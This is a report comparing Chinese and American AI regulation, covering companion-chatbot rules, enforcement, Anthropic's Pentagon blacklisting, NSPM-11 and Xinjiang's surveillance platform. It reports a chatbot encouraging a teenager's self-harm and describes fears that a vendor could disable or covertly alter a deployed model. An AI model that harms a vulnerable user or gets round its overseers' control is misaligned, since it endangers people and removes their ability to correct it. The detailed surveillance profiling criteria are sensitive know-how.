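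Technology companies and the Trump administration have tried to override such laws, a move known as pre-emption. The Senate rejected one broad attempt by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

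That month, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill. For three years, it would have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI, while letting states keep regulating how people use it. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

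Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a Senate proposal by Republican Marsha Blackburn that would override state laws only where they conflict with it. It would also require audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination by political viewpoint. Some American politicians therefore also want AI checked for its politics, but to prevent bias between viewpoints rather than to protect a ruling party. A law that forced chatbots to follow official political values would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

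By November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, and might advance it without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which improved the chances of a stricter bill in 2027, though Trump could still veto it.

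### Launching the same companion chatbot

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, remembers past conversations and accepts users aged 13 and over. In China, it would fall under rules on human-like services that took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research. Following Latham's account, the company would have to take these steps:

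1. Test its own model and file the service, or build on a model that another company has filed and register the app.
2. Carry out a separate safety assessment, covering users' ages, time spent, complaints and the handling of people in distress, and send the report to the provincial regulator before launch.
3. Set up a way to identify minors and give them a special mode with time limits. Parents must be able to see summaries of use, block characters and restrict spending.
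4. Obtain a guardian's consent for users under 14, and remove virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18.
5. Submit the app to app stores, which must check its assessment and filing before they list it.

The company needs another assessment when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also let users leave easily and may not design the chatbot to replace their social lives or make them dependent on it. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), users must get a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use.

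The final text was looser than the regulator's December 2025 draft in at least two respects. The draft banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, but Latham's summary of the final rules lists no such ban. The draft also required companies to get separate consent before training on any record of a user's conversations, while the final rules require it only for sensitive personal information in those conversations.

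In the United States, the company could launch without anybody's approval, but would have to follow the laws of the states where it has users. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires it to publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and avoid sexually explicit content. New York's law on AI companions requires a similar procedure, and the chatbot must tell all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a person. In Illinois, the company could not offer the chatbot as a therapist.

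A virtual boyfriend for a 16-year-old would be illegal in China. In California, it would be legal under Senate Bill 243 if the company gave the required notices and kept out sexually explicit content.

Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. Xin, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the American laws leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and requires companies to build social values into the product. This describes the statutes well, but American companies also have to consider how a jury might rule.

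### If the chatbot harms a minor

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about plans for self-harm, the chatbot encourages the plans, and the child is badly hurt. In China, the company would have broken rules requiring it to recognise the danger, intervene and promptly contact the child's guardian or emergency contact. Regulators could summon its executives, stop it from registering new users or order it to close the service.

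The fine would probably be small. When a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the companion rules set a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. Other laws can bring heavier penalties, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover for serious misuse of personal data. The family could also sue for damages under the Civil Code. For a large company, losing the right to operate would be a much greater threat than the fine under the companion rules.

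In the United States, the family could probably do more to the company than a regulator could. Senate Bill 243 lets people sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The family could also sue for negligence or for selling a defective product. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, so two days could cost the company as much as the largest Chinese fine under the companion rules.

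The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide that February. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms.

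The lawsuits seem to have changed the product without any new statute, but only after children had died. China's rules might have prevented such a relationship from starting if the company had correctly identified the child's age. But an American lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, and a family can sue without waiting for an official to act.

### Enforcement in both countries

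China's regulators often enforce their rules on AI. In April 2026 they began a campaign against AI products that companies had not filed with them, that filtered content badly or that lacked labels. In the first phase they took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, removed over 6 million items and dealt with 26,000 accounts, according to etnet's *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*.

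These totals are rough. ITHome's *网信部门整治 AI 假冒公众人物* (2026) gives a later running total, to early September, of 5.61 million items and 49,000 accounts. The item count is lower than the earlier one, but a running total should not fall. The totals also count unfiled chatbots together with social media posts.

Regulators also enforce the rules against large companies. In April 2026 they found that three ByteDance products, including the companion app Maoxiang, had not labelled AI content properly. etnet's *內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026) reported warnings, orders to correct the problem and action against the people responsible, but mentioned no fine. A year earlier, Shanghai's regulators summoned the company behind another companion app, Zhumengdao, because its characters produced vulgar content.

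Police also punish users. In the first half of 2026 they investigated more than 170 cases of people spreading rumours with AI and took action against more than 190 people, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局公布 10 起 AI 造谣典型案例* (2026). One person posted a fake video of a glass tourist bridge collapsing at Zhangjiajie and faced criminal measures. Another invented a story that a student's exam papers had been swapped and received an administrative penalty. The bridge video could have caused panic, but officials can also use the broad offence of disturbing public order against people who embarrass them.

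Compliance looks much worse than the number of rules suggests. Lianhe Zaobao reported in December 2026 that police had inspected AI models and services that were already on the official lists. More than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, and over 200 services had not met a basic cybersecurity requirement. Some companies had not obtained users' separate consent. The belief that weak privacy protection gives Chinese AI companies more data may therefore be partly right in practice, even though the written rules require consent.

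American enforcement produces fewer cases but much larger payments. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Facebook had earlier paid $650 million to settle claims that its face-tagging feature broke an Illinois law on biometric data. Both payments followed private lawsuits. The FTC's own AI cases have often been small. For example, DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", settled with the agency for $193,000.

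The FTC has also opened wider inquiries. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. A year later an official confirmed an investigation of large AI developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An inquiry can lead to a case but does not by itself limit what a company may release.

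### Whether the Chinese rules have slowed releases

The regulator has filed new services at a steady pace. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 120 new filings in May and June, and its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 124 in July and August. Another 133 in September and October brought the total to 1,245, plus 955 registered apps built on filed models. The number of generative AI users in China also grew 141.7 per cent in a year, to 602 million in December 2025, according to Zhang's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026).

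These figures show that regulation has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing AI products, but not whether it has delayed them. The notices leave out how many companies applied, how long they waited and how many gave up. Regulators could approve two services a day and still keep each one waiting for months. Compliance costs probably burden small companies most, because they need the same banks of test questions and library of at least 10,000 banned keywords as large ones.

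The evidence of a slowdown is better for companion chatbots. Xinhua reported that, shortly before the July rules took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent announced that they were suspending the AI agent features of their platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October was human-like. Some of the suspended features may return once companies finish their assessments, but in this part of the market Chinese rules appear to have made companies withdraw products already available.

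China's rules on commercial AI have not necessarily slowed its most advanced research. A company can train a stronger model while it waits for permission to release the last one, because the generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public. The ethics measures do cover research, but they are so new that it is unclear whether committees will delay or reject much of it.

### Limits on companies and limits on the state

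Most of these Chinese rules restrain companies for the state's benefit as well as the public's. The regulator can demand changes to a chatbot, inspect the company and require it to cooperate with the inspection. Identity checks and stored network logs can help police find critics of the government as well as fraudsters. A company that follows every rule may therefore protect its users better from its own conduct but expose them more to the state.

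The main rules on generative AI also do not apply to a ministry that uses a model internally, because the ministry is not offering a service to the public. Separate rules govern police use of face recognition, and other laws require companies to assist the state.

American commercial rules leave a similar gap. California can fine a company for a dangerous chatbot, but its law on companion chatbots does not govern how the Pentagon uses the underlying model. Limits on the government's own use come mainly from the Constitution, Pentagon policy and contracts.

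A Chinese company could therefore spend months making its chatbot acceptable for teenagers and then sell a version of the same model to the PLA. Neither the rules on human-like services nor the 90 per cent pass rate would apply to that sale.

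## Whether companies, courts and legislatures can refuse the state

An American company can refuse to let the armed forces use its AI in a particular way, and it can sue if the government punishes it. Neither step stops the Pentagon from buying similar software elsewhere. A Chinese company can avoid military work by not bidding for it. But no Chinese company is known to have openly refused a PLA demand, and one that did could not turn to an independent court if the authorities retaliated.

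### Google and Project Maven

Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. It also published AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The Pentagon did not punish Google. Palantir took Google's place, and the programme continued.

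In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, Google removed both pledges and replaced them with a general commitment to human oversight, international law and human rights. Two of its senior executives argued that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition. Google has since signed a Pentagon contract without the limits that Anthropic wanted. Google was free to make and drop the promise as it chose, and the public had no say in either decision.

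### The two limits in Anthropic's contract

Anthropic wanted to keep working for the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

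These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The limits did not worry the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 then ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The term lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's own rules prohibit.

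The law permits much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. Directive 3000.09 allows the Pentagon to approve autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully buy a million people's location records. Its staff could never read them all, but a model could use them to build a profile of each person. On weapons, Amodei argued more narrowly that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

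### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to the government and the second that the government cannot do without it.

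Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. It ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Because each statute has its own route to court, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

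### Two courts and two statutes

In late March, Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in California, which blocked the government's measures while the case continued. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her view that the government seemed to be punishing the company "for criticizing the government's contracting position". Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government appealed.

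On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair process before imposing the penalties. She also found that the designation violated the statute it was based on, which covers only the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

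The government's own conduct undermined its case. Its whole rationale was set out in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging had been taken. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Immediately after the measures, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and telling it "we are very close here".

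Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, as MeriTalk noted, and did not order it to accept Anthropic's limits or keep buying Claude. The ruling protected Anthropic after it refused to support certain uses of its AI, without protecting anyone from those uses.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The statute in that case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously", should mean something hostile or deceptive.

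By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. By that reasoning, almost any software supplier could be a risk. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying.

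The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin thought the Pentagon wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit thought the contract dispute was the reason, since the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. If the D.C. Circuit is right, an American company may criticise military AI freely, but the Pentagon can still blacklist it for insisting on a contract term.

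For now, the Washington ruling matters more in practice, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. Vincent (2026) had already reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to finish moving its classified workloads.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. No settlement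 was known by early December.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because most of its business came from other customers. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A small drone-software firm whose only large customer is the Pentagon has the same legal rights but might go bankrupt before a judge ruled.

### The government's case

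Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but neither can remove the head of a private company. If vendors set the limits on military AI, those limits would depend on which firm won the contract and could change whenever that firm changed its mind, as Google did. A vendor might also interpret a vague term such as "mass surveillance" more strictly than the Pentagon expected, perhaps in the middle of an operation.

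Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company does not make military decisions merely by declining to sell something. But the government's argument is stronger when only a few companies can build the best models. If all of them insisted on the same limit, it would work much like a law, though nobody elected them to make laws.

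The government also has good reason to demand that no supplier can switch off a deployed system. An army cannot plan operations around software that might stop working because its maker dislikes a war. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

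That worry applies to every vendor's models, however, and the Pentagon does not need an "any lawful use" term to address it. It could forbid a supplier from disabling or changing a model without permission and still agree not to use the model for mass surveillance.

### NSPM-11 and the rival companies

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that Trump signed while both cases were pending, mainly addresses the fear of losing control over AI systems. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not contain the phrase "any lawful use".

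As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement extends to subcontractors. The memorandum does not specify whether merely asking for a usage limit counts as such conduct. Breaking Defense interpreted the order as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI.

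Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers. Breaking Defense pointed out that this would let the National Security Agency keep using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. So the government may tolerate a refusal from a company whose product it badly wants.

Nguyen and Horowitz separate two questions in the dispute: who controls a deployed system, and what the government may lawfully do with it. The ban on disabling systems settles the first question in the government's favour. On the second, the memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and leaves weapons to the revision of Directive 3000.09. But Anthropic was concerned about surveillance that might be lawful. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on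 AI* (2026), said the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum also creates no rights that a citizen could enforce in court.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but also limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The weapons limit applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the limit adds little to the existing rules. The Pentagon can easily agree to the limit because it writes the policy that the limit depends on.

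### Vendor refusal and legislation

People who share Anthropic's concerns can still object that a company's own ethical limits are a poor substitute for a law. A contract limit covers only one company's product and ends with the contract, and Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was complying with its limits. A statute would cover every supplier and be harder to withdraw.

Refusal still has some value while there is no such statute, though that value depends on someone eventually enacting one. A developer may know better than a general when its model fails, and it can act without waiting for a majority in Congress. If it refuses publicly, legislators also learn of a demand that might otherwise have stayed in private emails. Supporters who filed briefs for Anthropic included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

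Congress has enacted little that would settle the dispute. Its defence act for 2025 requires reports on autonomous weapons and includes a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in decisions on nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's unfinished bill on human judgment would go much further.

*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July on another proposal, a defence bill in Congress that would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. If the bill became law and covered both statutes, it would remove the ground on which Anthropic lost in Washington. It would not limit what the Pentagon does with another company's model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* also mentions a Senate bill that would require large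 AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents.

### What Chinese law requires of companies

American officials often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law as proof that Chinese companies cannot refuse the state. The article requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

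China's National Intelligence Law sets some formal limits on intelligence work. Article 8 requires that work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 27 lets people report agents who exceed their powers, but the complaints go to other officials. The law gives companies no specific procedure for challenging a request in court.

American law can also compel companies to help with intelligence. In 2007 Yahoo objected to orders to hand over foreign users' communications and fought them in a secret surveillance court. It lost, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public learned the details only years later. Yahoo's right to object did not spare it from complying, but it meant that judges outside the intelligence agencies had to examine the demand.

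Article 7 is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers intelligence work, such as handing over data, and does not require a software company to build a targeting system for the PLA. The defence law's duty to assist the armed forces comes closer to requiring this, and China's mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian resources in an emergency. But the authorities rarely need to cite any of these laws. They control licences, state contracts, bank loans and the police, so a manager who expects trouble for refusing may agree before anyone mentions the law.

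### Courts and the legislature in China

The Chinese constitution protects courts from interference by administrative bodies, social organisations and individuals, but it does not exempt them from the Party's leadership. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to reject "judicial independence" as a mistaken Western idea.

Chinese companies sue government agencies over matters such as fines and land, and sometimes win. But Article 13 of the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in national defence. A Chinese company that the PLA blacklisted for refusing a contract term would therefore find it very hard to bring the kind of case that Anthropic brought in California.

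It has been easier for Chinese companies to challenge the Pentagon. The phone maker Xiaomi sued in Washington after the Defense Department listed it as a Chinese military company, and won an injunction in March 2021.

Jack Ma's experience shows that public criticism of the state can be risky in China. In October 2020 Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, attacked the country's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, his payments company, which had expected to raise more than $30 billion. The speech may not have been the only reason, because regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending. Ant did not challenge the decision in court. It apologised to investors and reorganised its business as the regulators wanted.

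The National People's Congress could in theory pass a law limiting military AI. Its Standing Committee has occasionally resisted the government. In 1999 it narrowly failed to pass a fuel-tax measure, which it approved later that year. But a fuel tax does not challenge the Party's control of the army. No Chinese legislator is known to have proposed a binding limit on the PLA's use of AI that the military opposed.

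### Who supplies the PLA

In practice, military-civil fusion looks more like a market than a system of forced labour. The PLA publishes tenders, and companies and universities compete for them. For CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024.

State-owned defence groups and the research institutes tied to them were still the leading suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, companies that report no state ownership. Most of these vendors were founded after 2010. Civilian universities also won contracts, including some without a long history of defence work.

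The notices leave out secret purchases and do not show how many companies chose not to bid. A count of contracts also does not show how much each was worth or whether the product worked. Still, the PLA has so many willing suppliers that compulsion is mostly unnecessary. If one firm refused to sell on moral grounds, the PLA could usually buy from another, much as the Pentagon did after Google and Anthropic refused.

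### Chinese companies that keep their distance

Some Chinese companies have publicly rejected military uses of their products. In October 2022, the robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other firms in promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. In May 2024, during an exercise in Cambodia, the PLA showed a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. The PLA could have bought the robot from a dealer, so Unitree may have made its promise sincerely and still been unable to prevent the military from arming its robots.

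DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it did not want its products used in combat, but soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones.

These companies sell abroad, so they have a commercial motive to distance themselves from the PLA. A reputation for arming it can drive away foreign customers or put them on an American blacklist. The Pentagon listed DJI as a Chinese military company in 2022 despite its denials. American sanctions may therefore restrain some Chinese firms more than any Chinese law does. The sanctions have little effect on a company that sells only in China, and they deter a firm less once it has been listed, because it then has less to lose by taking the PLA's money.

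Neither Unitree nor DJI is known to have turned down a direct request from the PLA. A Chinese executive may have refused one quietly, by quoting a high price or claiming to lack staff. But that would protect only the executive's own company, because nobody else would learn what the PLA had asked for.

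## Whether weaker restraints lead to more surveillance and repression

The best-documented abuse of surveillance technology in either country took place in Xinjiang, a region in western China where police used a data platform to choose people for investigation and detention. No known abuse of surveillance in the United States matches it. Weak restraints help explain why nobody in China could stop the platform, but they don't explain why officials went so much further in Xinjiang than in Shanghai, where the same national laws apply.

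### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data about Xinjiang's residents and alerts officials to people it marks as suspicious. The most detailed public account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to access the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered a version from November 2017. They had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see the instructions officers received through the app but not how the central system chose its targets.

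The platform drew on street cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones. At some checkpoints, "data doors" recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. Officials typed in what the sensors could not pick up, such as a person's blood type, height and religious status. Many collected this information during compulsory home visits, for which Xinjiang had mobilised 200,000 officials since 2014.

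The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. A few had some connection to violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives, but most did not. The list included people who seldom used their front door, had stopped using a smartphone, had too many children or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online. People could come under investigation merely because a relative had a new phone number.

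If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, for example, the platform sent an officer the dates and the meter reading. The officer visited and picked an explanation, such as renovation or new appliances, from a menu. A resident with no explanation counted as suspicious. The officer then decided whether the police should investigate further.

The app's code contained three possible instructions for people the platform recognised at a checkpoint: collect information, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Others could no longer travel. One man told Human Rights Watch that he set off an alarm at a shopping centre a week after police released him from detention. When he asked whether he should stay at home, an officer said that would be better.

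Interviews like this cannot show how often an alert led to detention, but a leaked official bulletin gives figures for one week in June 2017. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published it in 2019. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people. The Chinese government called the camps vocational training centres that countered extremism, and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. Most of the evidence about the platform dates from before then, so it is a poor guide to how the system works today.

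The software was cruder than the authorities claimed. Much of it seemed to follow simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate the driver". The platform depended on a huge staff to follow up its alerts, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness. The app also scored officials on how well they did their tasks, and the campaign behind it punished officials who seemed disloyal. Officers took a greater personal risk by letting a harmless person go than by detaining too many people.

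### Policing and censorship in the rest of China

More recent reports suggest that Chinese authorities are adding language models to their older tools. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for training a model to find politically sensitive posts. One was a business owner's complaint about police extorting money from local firms. Older censorship software searches for banned words, but a language model can recognise a complaint that avoids them. The leak did not reveal who built the system or whether anyone was using it.

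OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, the largest Muslim group in Xinjiang. In February 2026, the company described another user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, who kept notes on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. OpenAI competes with Chinese companies and could see only what these users typed, so its reports are better evidence of what some officials wanted than of what the police have deployed.

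China has tightened its rules on face recognition, mainly for companies. Under measures that took effect on 1 June 2025, a gym or housing estate needs a specific purpose for scanning faces and normally has to offer another way to prove identity. Nobody may install face recognition devices in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. An organisation that stores face data on 100,000 or more people must file with the regulator.

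Face-recognition devices in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with visible signs. Public security is the police's own job, so the necessity requirement restrains them very little. The measures do not require a warrant, nor do they limit face searches to serious crimes or let an outside body inspect watch lists. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies, but it lets them act within their legal powers and skip notifying people when notice would interfere with their duties. Laursen noted in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that an earlier version of the rules would not have required security forces to get permission to identify people.

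### Whether police AI reduces protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether Chinese police buy face recognition to control unrest, and whether it works. They compared news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases from 7,837 Chinese firms that make face-recognition AI. They found these purchases in a database of nearly 3 million government contracts.

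The researchers tracked each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for AI, so the researchers also used the weather to estimate how unrest affects AI purchases. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest, but the police do not control it. The researchers predicted local unrest from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They found that the predicted unrest had an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 on purchases. The method involves some random choices, however, and the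 median estimate across 100 repetitions was 0.24.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at weather that usually leads to unrest and tested whether it had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. When the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

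This is good evidence that police AI helps to suppress protest, but it is not conclusive. Although the weather is close to random, police forces choose how much AI to buy, and a force that bought more might also have recruited more informers. Beraja and colleagues checked some rival explanations, including police hiring and the career incentives of local politicians, and their result held. But two of the four versions of their main estimate are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

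The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang because its main analysis leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which signed almost 40 per cent of the region's police AI contracts. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

### Innovation and exports

The same study found that repression can help the companies that supply it. The study classed a police contract as politically motivated if it followed a quarter of above-average unrest in the same prefecture. In the two years after winning their first such contract, firms produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers.

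To check whether the firms had benefited simply from having a government customer, the researchers compared them with firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. The police suppliers still produced nearly 10 more products. When the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to about four, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The difference was clearer when they used the weather to identify places with unrest. They counted the products but did not measure their quality.

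Access to police data is one likely reason for the extra products. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared police contracts in places where the police could collect a lot of surveillance video with those in places where they could collect little. Firms with the data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial AI software. This supports the argument that weak privacy protection gives Chinese firms an advantage, at least in face recognition, but it doesn't show that the PLA benefits.

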